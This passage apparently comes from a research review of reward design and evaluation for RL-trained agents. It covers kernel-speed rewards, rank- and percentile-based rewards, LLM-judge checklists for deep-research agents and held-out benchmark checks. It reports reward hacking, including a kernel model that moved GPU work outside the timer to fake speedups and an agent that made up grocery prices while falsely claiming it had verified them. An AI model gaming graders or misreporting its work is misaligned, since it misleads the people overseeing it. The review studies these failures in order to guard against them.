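The reward gives partial credit for an honest near miss, which the target check alone would not. But as the paper describes it, the special rule covers 0 but not −1, so the failure code of −1 gets a higher reward than an honest error of 0.8. The test-time filter would reject that failure code.

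The reference also has problems. The single agent scored only 11 out of 100 on the benchmark, so some of its stored values may themselves be defaults, and the rule against zeros doesn't apply when the reference is 0. For the 7% of queries without a reference, the paper says it rescales the other two weights from 0.10 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.60, but rescaling would give 0.20 and 0.80. With the stated weights, any finite number appears to earn 0.40.

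The reward guides a search over workflows, which are arrangements of agents with different roles. Every workflow uses GPT-5, whose weights never change. One search method, AFlow, explores a tree of possible workflows. Another, GPTSwarm, adjusts the connections between agents using a relative of REINFORCE. A search that keeps only the best candidate needs just the order of the rewards, so their spacing matters less than in GRPO. A loophole in the reward matters as much as in GRPO, because the search can select a single candidate that benefits from it.

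The best workflow scored 32.0, almost three times the single agent's score. Most of the gain came from producing realistic output on more queries. Among realistic outputs, the strongest workflows met about the same share of targets as the single agent. It is unclear how much the reward contributed, because the workflows were compared with a single agent and not with the same searches guided by the original score. MetaAgent, which writes a workflow in one round without selecting among candidates, also beat the single agent.

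### AI4AI-Bench: credit for falling short by less

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) uses a continuous score designed with reinforcement learning in mind. The benchmark gives an agent four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The modified code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator measures the resulting model. Chi and colleagues rejected a pass/fail reward based on whether this model beats one trained with the original code, because it would give the same score to the many attempts that fail.

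Their score uses three reference points: x₀, the result of a model that knows nothing about the task; x_b, the result of the original code; and x\*, the best possible value. A function φ puts the metric on a suitable scale, with higher values being better. The score is

S(x) = 0.1 × [φ(x) − φ(x₀)] / [φ(x_b) − φ(x₀)] up to the baseline

S(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [φ(x) − φ(x_b)] / [φ(x\*) − φ(x_b)] above it

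An uninformative model therefore scores 0, the original code 0.1 and a perfect result 1. An attempt that returns no model also scores 0.

One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, with 1 being the best value. The original code reaches 53.4, and one agent's code reached 16.2. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, Chi and colleagues apply φ(x) = −ln x before computing the score. The loss fell from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the distance to 0, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. On the raw perplexity scale, the same improvement covers 71% of the distance to 1.

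The score still distinguishes between attempts that fall below the baseline. On a coding task where the original algorithm's model solves 12.7% of problems, an attempt that reaches 9.9% scores 0.078.

Whether a pass/fail reward would be too sparse depends on the task. Across the whole benchmark, only 124 of 290 attempts scored below the baseline, but on that coding task only 2 of 29 clearly beat it. The extra information in a continuous score is also more useful when attempts take a lot of compute, and here a group of eight attempts could take up to 128 GPU-hours.

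Giving the baseline a reward of 0.1 compresses the rewards of attempts that fall below it. If every attempt in a GRPO group falls below the baseline, dividing by the standard deviation cancels this compression, and the best attempt still gets a strong positive advantage. The compression does matter in groups with attempts on both sides of the baseline. On a task that averages image classifiers, where the baseline accuracy is 68.6%, one percentage point of accuracy adds about 20 times as much reward above the baseline as below it.

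Equally good attempts can also receive different continuous scores. Several attempts on the coding task reached 12.5%, 12.6% or 12.7%, and rerunning the same code could easily reverse their order. Chi and colleagues used the score to compare existing agents, so its value as a reward remains untested.

### When a few tasks dominate

Speedups vary widely between programs. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Over 250 kernels, the median speedup was 1.42× but the mean was 3.12×, because a minority of kernels sped up far more than the rest. The largest speedup, 120×, alone contributes 0.48 to the mean. Another kernel became 64 times faster when the model found that multiplying by a diagonal matrix doesn't require a full matrix multiplication, but most kernels don't contain such an obvious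 waste of work.

*SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of 498 tasks about speeding up real software, adjusts for this by dividing the agent's speedup by an expert's. A ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The benchmark then combines the ratios r₁ to r_N using a harmonic mean:

score = N / Σᵢ [1 / max(rᵢ, 0.001)]

The harmonic mean gives low ratios great influence because it divides the number of tasks by the sum of the ratios' reciprocals. A task with a ratio of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while a task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and scored the floor value on the other would score 498/1,497, or about 0.33.

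The differences in scale reappear in this sum. The benchmark gives a broken patch a speedup of 1, as if the agent had changed nothing. If the expert made the program twice as fast, a broken patch has a ratio of 0.5 and adds 2 to the sum. If the expert made it 500 times as fast, a broken patch adds 500.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, measured the effect on eight public submissions. The ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score weight, although they make up 2% of the benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task accounted for 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 86% of the expert's speedup on its median task, but its overall score of 0.116 suggests about an eighth.

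Raising the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2, changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor. Someone who cares most about avoiding disasters might prefer the original rule, but under that rule the leaderboard mostly measures performance on a handful of tasks.

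A training reward scores one attempt at a time, so it doesn't need a rule for combining tasks. But if a team used each task's term in the sum as a penalty, the same few tasks could dominate the updates. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove the differences in scale between tasks, but not the effect of an outlier within a group. Suppose four correct programs have speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 20. Their advantages are −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and +1.73, so the update hardly distinguishes the three ordinary programs.

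One remedy is to use the logarithm of the speedup as the reward. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) does this and caps the result at 4, so with base-2 logarithms all speedups above 16× get the same reward. In the example, the gap between the advantages of the 1.1× and 1.3× programs grows from 0.02 to 0.15.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, discarded much more. They gave a kernel −1 if it was wrong, 1 if it was correct, 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch code, and 3 if it beat PyTorch's automatic optimiser by more than 5% as well. Their argument was that some kernels are much easier to speed up than others, so the raw speedup says little about the quality of the code. They used PPO, which doesn't normalise rewards within groups of attempts at the same task. The table shows the results on 250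 kernels:

| Reward | Correct | Faster than the optimiser | Average speedup over the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Four levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of outliers. The four-level reward closely resembles the measure in the third column, so an advantage there is expected. The larger average speedup is more surprising, because the reward gives the same 3 points to a kernel 6% faster than the optimiser as to one six times faster.

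### Ranking programs against human ones

Another way to remove the scale is to rank a new program's speed against that of human programs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, did this for contest problems with many human solutions. The model writes a program in one attempt, without seeing how fast it runs. The grader times the program on each test, finds its percentile among the human solutions, and averages the percentiles over the tests. The most successful reward was 1 if the program was correct and in the fastest 30%, and −1 otherwise.

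Chambon and colleagues compared this with other rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5. The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct, and the percentages that were also among the fastest half or the fastest 30% of human solutions:

| Reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
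| Running time, if correct | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Exact percentile, if correct | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| Correctness points plus speed points | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Speed only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

All the speed rewards in the table use the improved tests, which include large inputs that take longer to run, so the second row is the fair baseline. Compared with it, the pass/fail percentile reward doubled the share of programs in the fastest 30% and left correctness about the same. From repeated runs, Chambon and colleagues estimate that a difference of about 2 points in the "Fastest 50%" column is enough to rule out chance, so the 10.7-point gain is well supported.

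Summing separate points for correctness and speed did harm because a fast program could earn points even when its answer was wrong. QuarkMedSearch made the same mistake with format points. The harm was much smaller with a larger model, CWM 32B, and the summed reward did about as well on speed as the pass/fail reward.

The exact percentile did worse than a simple threshold even though it contains more information, and the reason is less obvious. Chambon and colleagues think that coarse rewards filter out timing noise. Another possible explanation is the size of the gap between rewards. With the exact percentile, a correct program at the 25th percentile earns 0.75 and one at the 35th earns 0.65, a gap of 0.1. With the threshold, the gap is 2. Chambon and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the larger gap produces a stronger push towards speed.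 When they narrowed the range of rewards for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1, the share in the fastest half fell from 24.3% to 21.4%. That fits the second explanation, but noise may matter too.

Under the threshold, a correct program that just misses the fastest 30% gets the same reward as one that doesn't compile, and once every attempt in a group is fast enough, the group provides no training signal. Even an exact percentile doesn't measure the size of an improvement, because a program slightly faster than the best human solution ranks the same as one 100 times faster. Percentiles also require a collection of human solutions, which most software doesn't have.

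On problems outside the training set, training with the threshold produced faster programs but slightly fewer correct ones. On LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, 53.9% of CWM 32B's programs were correct after training with the threshold, compared with 56.4% after ordinary correctness training. Excluding ties, the threshold-trained model's median correct program was faster in 82.9% of comparisons.

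Rewarding program speed requires reliable timing. When Chambon and colleagues reran identical programs on the machines that were also training the model, their speed percentiles moved by 41.2 points on average. With that much noise, a reward for reaching the fastest 30% would often depend on luck. On separate, isolated machines, percentiles moved by about 3 points.

The size of the improvement matters as well as the noise. Chen and colleagues reran expert patches from three speed benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. In SWE-Perf, the median patch changed the running time by 0.03%, while the typical variation between runs was 1.41 percentage points. Only 11 of its 140 patches still met the benchmark's standard on every run. Rewards from the other 129 tasks could easily reinforce a change that did nothing.

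### Ranking attempts against each other

If there are no human solutions, a grader can rank the model's attempts against each other. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this method, RiVER, in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*. They trained models on 12 programming contests in which each program searches for a good solution to a problem whose best solution is unknown, such as planning a short route. The score measures the quality of the solution, not the program's speed.

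Each of the 16 programs in a group runs on the same ten hidden inputs. Averaging the raw scores causes what Lin and colleagues call scale dominance. If program B beats program A by 10 points on each of nine inputs but loses by 1,000 points on the tenth, A has the higher average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't correct this, because the averaging has already happened.

RiVER ranks the programs separately on each input. With G programs in the group, a program of rank r earns

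- −1 if its output is invalid
- 1 if it ranks first
- (G − 1 − r)/(G − 3) − 0.5 otherwise, with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1

In a group of 16, second place earns 0.5, and the reward falls steadily to −0.5 in 15th place. Tied programs share the average of their ranks, so two programs tied for first have rank 1.5 and earn 0.5 each. RiVER averages these rewards over the inputs and uses the result as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation, so a group of 16 invalid programs, each with a reward of −1, still changes the policy.

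The extra reward for first place addresses what Lin and colleagues call frequency dominance. A model may write the same mediocre program many times and a better one only once. Suppose one program scores 100, nine copies of a common approach score 90, and six poor programs score 50. The mean is 75.6. Under ordinary GRPO, the nine copies together get 5.3 times as much positive weight as the best program. Under RiVER, each copy gets 0.19 and the best program gets 1, so the copies together still get more weight, but only 1.7 times as much.

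Lin and colleagues compared RiVER with simpler rewards on two models. The rating comes from ALE-Bench, a set of similar contests, and the other figure is the average percentage of problems solved on three ordinary pass/fail programming benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, rating | Qwen3-8B, solved | GLM-Z1-9B, rating | GLM-Z1-9B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 845 | 48.6 | 805 | 42.8 |
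| Raw score | 903 | 48.7 | 886 | 44.7 |
| 1 for the best raw score, 0 otherwise | 926 | 48.4 | 915 | 45.0 |
| Score normalised on each input | 935 | 48.2 | 929 | 44.7 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5 | 931 | 43.9 |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0 | 962 | 46.2 |

Normalising the scores on each input improved the ratings of both models, which supports the idea that scale was a problem. Replacing normalised scores with evenly spaced ranks raised Qwen's rating by 25 points but GLM's by only 2. The extra reward for first place added about 30 points to each model's rating.

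Lin and colleagues also conclude that training on raw scores doesn't transfer to ordinary programming problems. That holds for Qwen, but GLM gained 1.9 points on those problems when trained on raw scores and 3.5 when trained with RiVER. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Ranks don't show how much better one program scored than another. If a contest adds up raw scores, program A in the earlier example is better than program B, but RiVER would give B the higher reward. Ranks within a group also don't show how good the group is. The best of 16 poor programs gets the same reward as the best of 16 excellent ones, whereas a percentile among human solutions would distinguish them.

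In RiVER, a reward that made fine distinctions between scores worked better than a winner-take-all reward, while Chambon and colleagues got their best results from a simple threshold. Part of the reason may be that RiVER's evaluators score an output the same way each time, so a small difference in score is real, whereas a small difference in running time is often noise. The two all-or-nothing rewards also differ, because any number of attempts can pass a threshold but normally only one can win.

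### Fooling the timer

A model can hack a speed reward whenever the timer misses some of the work. Li and colleagues found this in their early training runs. KernelBench, the benchmark they used, timed only part of the GPU's work, and 82 of the 250 generated programs had moved work outside that part. The measured speedup was 18×, but the computation was no faster.

The benchmark's evaluation used the same timer, so its score would have risen along with the reward. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to prevent the trick. They changed the timer to stop only after all of the program's GPU work has finished.

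They also added checks for tricks they hadn't thought of. When the reward jumps, a second model inspects the code for signs of cheating. If a program appears more than three times as fast as the original, they time it again on another GPU and accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. Repeating the measurement catches random timing errors, but a program that exploits a flaw in the timing method on one GPU may do the same on another. Dai and colleagues prevent the agent from editing the grading scripts.

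Li and colleagues also cap the normalised reward at 1.5. Without the cap, if one program in a group of eight has a false speedup and the rest perform equally, that program's advantage would be about 2.6. The cap slows the spread of the trick but doesn't stop it, because the advantage is still positive, and it limits the reward for real breakthroughs just as much. Percentiles and ranks also limit the reward for a false speedup, but they have the same weakness, because the program with the false speedup still ranks first.

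## Deep-research agents: higher training reward, lower benchmark results

A deep-research agent searches for sources over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. The report has no running time or test results to measure, so developers usually have a language model judge it against a checklist. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used this kind of score as the training reward for an agent in *DR Tulu*. The version with the highest training reward did far worse on outside benchmarks than a version with a lower reward.

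### A checklist that changes during training

Shao and colleagues first released the agent in November 2025. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 16,000 examples of research by stronger models, including GPT-5. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO on about 9,000 questions that need long answers. The agent can search the web, open pages and search the text of scientific papers.

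Each question has its own checklist. If criterion k has weight wₖ and the judge gives it a mark mₖ of 0, 0.5 or 1, the report's score is

S = Σₖ wₖmₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so meeting one lowers the score. Part of the checklist is fixed. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes this part for most questions after reading web search results about them.

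The rest changes as the agent learns. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the group's reports and can add criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. A new criterion might reward a fact that only some reports found, or penalise copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the reports. The system then drops any added criterion on which every report got the same mark, and keeps those whose marks have the largest standard deviations.

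Like CompoWorld's reweighting of checklist averages, this selection is meant to keep differences between attempts visible. But marks can also vary because the judge scores a vague criterion almost at random, so the system may keep a criterion that doesn't measure quality.

In a small test, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, with one initial criterion about citing the right source. Some of the answers contained irrelevant Python code, which that criterion did not cover. The changing checklist soon included a criterion against code, and the code became less common.

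The full reward also has small components for citations, number of searches and format. Format points did little harm here, because the format score reached its maximum early in training. The main results, in per cent, were:

| | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After SFT | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
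| After SFT and RL | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

RL added 11.7 points to the average, so training on a judge's marks can work. RL took 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with 136 for SFT. Removing the changing criteria lowered the average by at most 2 points, so they account for a small part of the gain.

A shorter experiment ran 500 steps of RL with fixed checklists on an earlier SFT model, and the average score across the four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7. Almost all of the gain came from ScholarQA-CS2, whose questions are about scientific literature, as all the training questions were. Its score rose by 9.4 points, while the score on ResearchQA fell by 1.7 and the other two hardly changed.

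### The run with the highest reward

To find out whether the SFT stage was necessary, Shao and colleagues ran the same RL training on the original Qwen3-8B. This run reached a higher training reward than the one that started from the SFT model, but its benchmark results were "dramatically lower". It scored much higher than the untrained model, but lower than a run whose SFT stage used only 5% of the examples. It also made many more tool calls than the run that started from the SFT model.

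Among runs from the same starting model, a higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores. So the reward was a reasonable guide to a run's progress but a bad way to choose between starting models. The changing checklist makes that choice even harder, because part of each run's reward comes from criteria written about its own reports. Only the score on the fixed criteria, which the team logged separately, measures the same thing in both runs.

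Shao and colleagues suggest several explanations:

- **Different criteria.** The benchmarks use their own checklists, and doctors wrote those in HealthBench. They may ask for things that the training checklists rarely mention.
- **Different judges.** GPT-4.1-mini marked the training reports. GPT-4.1 marks HealthBench, and Gemini models mark ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearchBench. The agent may have learned to please GPT-4.1-mini in ways that don't impress the others.
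- **Different starting models.** A weaker model writes fewer good reports. When every report in a group is poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features, and training then reinforces those features.

They left all three untested. The main results contain a little evidence about the second. ResearchQA also uses GPT-4.1-mini as its judge, so an agent that had mostly learned what that judge scores highly should have gained the most there. But RL added 7.2 points on ResearchQA, less than the 16.0 it added on ScholarQA-CS2 and the 14.7 on HealthBench. However, these gains are from the run that started from SFT, and the comparison with the other run leaves out ResearchQA.

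A direct test would need no more training. Both agents could answer the same new questions, and the training judge and a benchmark judge could each mark the answers with both kinds of checklist. If the agent trained without SFT lost its lead whenever the judge changed, the likely cause would be the training judge's preferences. If it lost its lead only when the checklist changed, the likely cause would be the criteria. If it never led on the new questions, the cause would be the questions.

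The reward can also fall while the agent improves. During the main run, the team's account with a search provider ran out of credit, so the search tool returned only errors. The reward dropped, but the model did significantly better on the benchmarks at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, just before the errors began.

### What makes a judge useful for training

The judge's accuracy may matter less than it seems. Shao and colleagues replaced the two GPT models that wrote the checklists and judged with them, using Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, for both jobs. After 1,000 steps of RL, the agent averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 under the GPT models and 53.9 before RL. The much weaker judge produced about three quarters of the gain achieved with the GPT models.

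*AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, 2026), a report on training general-purpose agents, explains that average accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge for group-relative training because a judge can be right about most criteria and still rank the attempts in a group incorrectly.

Take four attempts and a checklist of ten equally weighted criteria. The first two attempts really meet nine criteria and the other two meet eight. Judge A makes one mistake per attempt, marking the better attempts down and the worse ones up. Judge B makes three mistakes per attempt, but always in the same direction:

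| | Attempts 1 and 2 | Attempts 3 and 4 | Criteria marked correctly | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100% | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Judge A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 90% | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Judge B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

Judge A is more accurate, but training on its marks makes the worse attempts more likely. Judge B is too harsh by the same amount every time, so subtracting the group's mean removes the error. Judge A is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know how many criteria the agent meets.

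The Huawei team proposes assessing a judge on five measures instead of plain accuracy. The first is accuracy on individual criteria, calculated separately for basic and advanced criteria so that success on easy format checks can't hide failures on difficult procedures. The other four measure whether the judge ranks attempts within a group correctly, whether each advantage has the right sign, whether it has roughly the right size, and whether repeated marking gives the same result. A judge must reach a minimum on each measure as well as a good total. The team bases its argument on how group-relative updates work, and four of the five measures require a set of attempts that already have trustworthy marks.

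Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether models that judge well also train other models well. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, using groups of eight answers. Either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers during training. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models' answers on two test sets per subject, giving 16 comparisons for each change to the judge.

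They changed three things about how the judge worked:

- whether it marked each criterion true or false or gave it a rating from 0 to 10
- whether it wrote a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all
- whether it marked one criterion per call or the whole checklist at once

For each version, they recorded the tie rate (the share of answer pairs in a group with equal rewards) and the share of silent groups. A group can have many ties without being silent. If six of eight answers earn 0.8 and the other two earn 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied (54%), but the group still provides a training signal.

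Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they also led to better test scores in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating gets partial credit for being close to the reference and a verdict doesn't. With the smaller judge, ratings led to better scores in only three of eight comparisons. The total of 10 out of 16 isn't strong evidence that ratings improve test scores, since 16 coin tosses give at least 10 heads 23% of the time.

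Fewer ties didn't always mean better training, either. The table shows two changes that greatly increased ties, both for Qwen3-1.7B. The test scores run from 0 to 1, and the two figures are for the outside benchmark and for held-out questions from the training dataset:

| Judge and subject | Version | Tied pairs | Silent groups | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261, 0.321 |
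| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262, 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558, 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Whole checklist at once | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547, 0.494 |

In the first case, ties doubled and silent groups became six times as common, with no loss in test scores. In the second, a similar increase came with lower scores. One difference is that marking the whole checklist at once also made the smaller judge more lenient, so it accepted more answers that didn't meet the criteria. The lower scores may come from those wrong verdicts rather than the ties. The tie rates come from a single training run per version, while the test scores are averages over several runs, so the two can be compared only approximately.

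Having the judge write its critique after its verdict gave the highest test score, sometimes jointly, in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on the mistake. That would explain the advantage over writing the critique first. But the advantage over writing no critique must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, because a critique can't change a verdict that the judge has already given.

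The study's evaluation judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was separate from the training judges but not wholly independent of them. It belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, and the two may share biases. It was also one of the three models whose marks defined which verdicts counted as correct.

### A Linux agent on an outside benchmark

A gap between training reward and benchmark results can occur without a judge. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with an objective reward. In each task, the agent has to find short codes, called flags, hidden in a Linux system. For example, a flag may be in an extended attribute, a kind of file metadata that ordinary listing and search commands don't show.

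The training environments contain eight flags each, and the agent has up to 18 turns. Its reward is

R = 15 × flags found − turns used − wrong submissions

Bradway and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice with GRPO. One run started from the original model. The other started after a brief SFT stage on 492 successful attempts by another model, which was meant only to teach the right format for tool calls. They tested both on 15 hiding techniques held out of training and on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a security competition:

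| | Highest training reward | Held-out techniques | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 11.6% | 23% |
| RL only | +1.45 | 27.6% | 32% |
| SFT, then RL | +27.0 | 43.6% | 23% |

The difference in reward is large. An agent that uses all 18 turns and makes no wrong submissions must find three flags to earn +27, but only about 1.3 on average to earn +1.45. The run with the higher reward also did better than the other run on the held-out techniques, but it did no better than the original model on the outside benchmark.

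Both runs used the same reward formula, and the agent with the higher reward was also better on tasks like those in training. The order reversed only when the kind of task changed, so the reward alone can't explain the reversal. The SFT stage may have made the agent's habits too specific to the training environments, but Bradway and colleagues didn't isolate its effect. Each version had only one training run, and a difference of nine tasks in 100 could easily be due to chance.

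SFT is unlikely to be a general explanation. In DR Tulu, the run without SFT had the higher reward and the worse benchmark results, whereas here the run with SFT did. In both cases, the runs being compared started from different models.

### What an independent check can show

A score used for training needs an independent check because optimisation can raise it without improving anything else. The usual check is a held-out test split, which contains new tasks of the same kind and uses the same grader. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how much such a split reveals about models trained with RL.

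They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the oracle, on the test questions themselves. Both then took the test. If P_train and P_oracle are their scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was close to zero on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one (HeadQA) in healthcare:

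| Benchmark | Untrained | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

With SFT on worked solutions, the gap on MATH was 35%. This contrast is imperfect because SFT lowered the model's MATH score whichever questions it used. The scores listed for SFT on HeadQA's test questions are also identical to the untrained models' scores, which suggests a copying error.

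A near-zero gap shows that training on the test questions gave no measurable advantage. A high score on unseen questions from such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than training on the test would have taught it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish further progress.

The gap alone doesn't establish that conclusion. A model that learned a general skill from the training questions would also match the oracle, so the gap can't distinguish good generalisation from an undemanding test. It also doesn't show that scores have reached a ceiling, since the oracle solved only 42.6% of DeepScaler. The oracle probably didn't do better partly because a group of attempts gives no training signal on a question the model never solves, even when it practises on that question. Nor can the gap reveal a flaw in the training grader, because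 it is measured with that same grader.

To look beyond the usual split, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training problems. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.25 percentage points on the nearest set and lowered it by 2.5 on the farthest. A 2.5-point loss is only two problems, but the gains shrank with each increase in distance, and a smaller model showed the same pattern. None of these models was an agent working through a long task, so it is still unclear whether agents have similarly small gaps.

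The choice of check depends on which problem a developer suspects:

| What differs from training | What a worse result can reveal |
|---|---|
| Only the tasks | Memorised answers, or skills limited to the training tasks |
| Only the judge | Habits that please the training judge |
| Only the criteria | Qualities missing from the training checklist |
| Everything | That some of the gain didn't carry over, but not why |

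DR Tulu's benchmarks mostly fall in the last row. They exposed the problem with the highest-reward run but couldn't identify its cause.

A test also becomes less independent when developers use it to make choices. In a further experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues report the highest test score from any checkpoint in each run. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest makes the result look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test.

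Reading the attempts can reveal faults that don't show up in any score. Huawei's *AgentOmnia* audits suspicious attempts that earned high rewards. In one, an agent planning purchases made up prices for groceries that weren't listed and falsely claimed to have verified the total.
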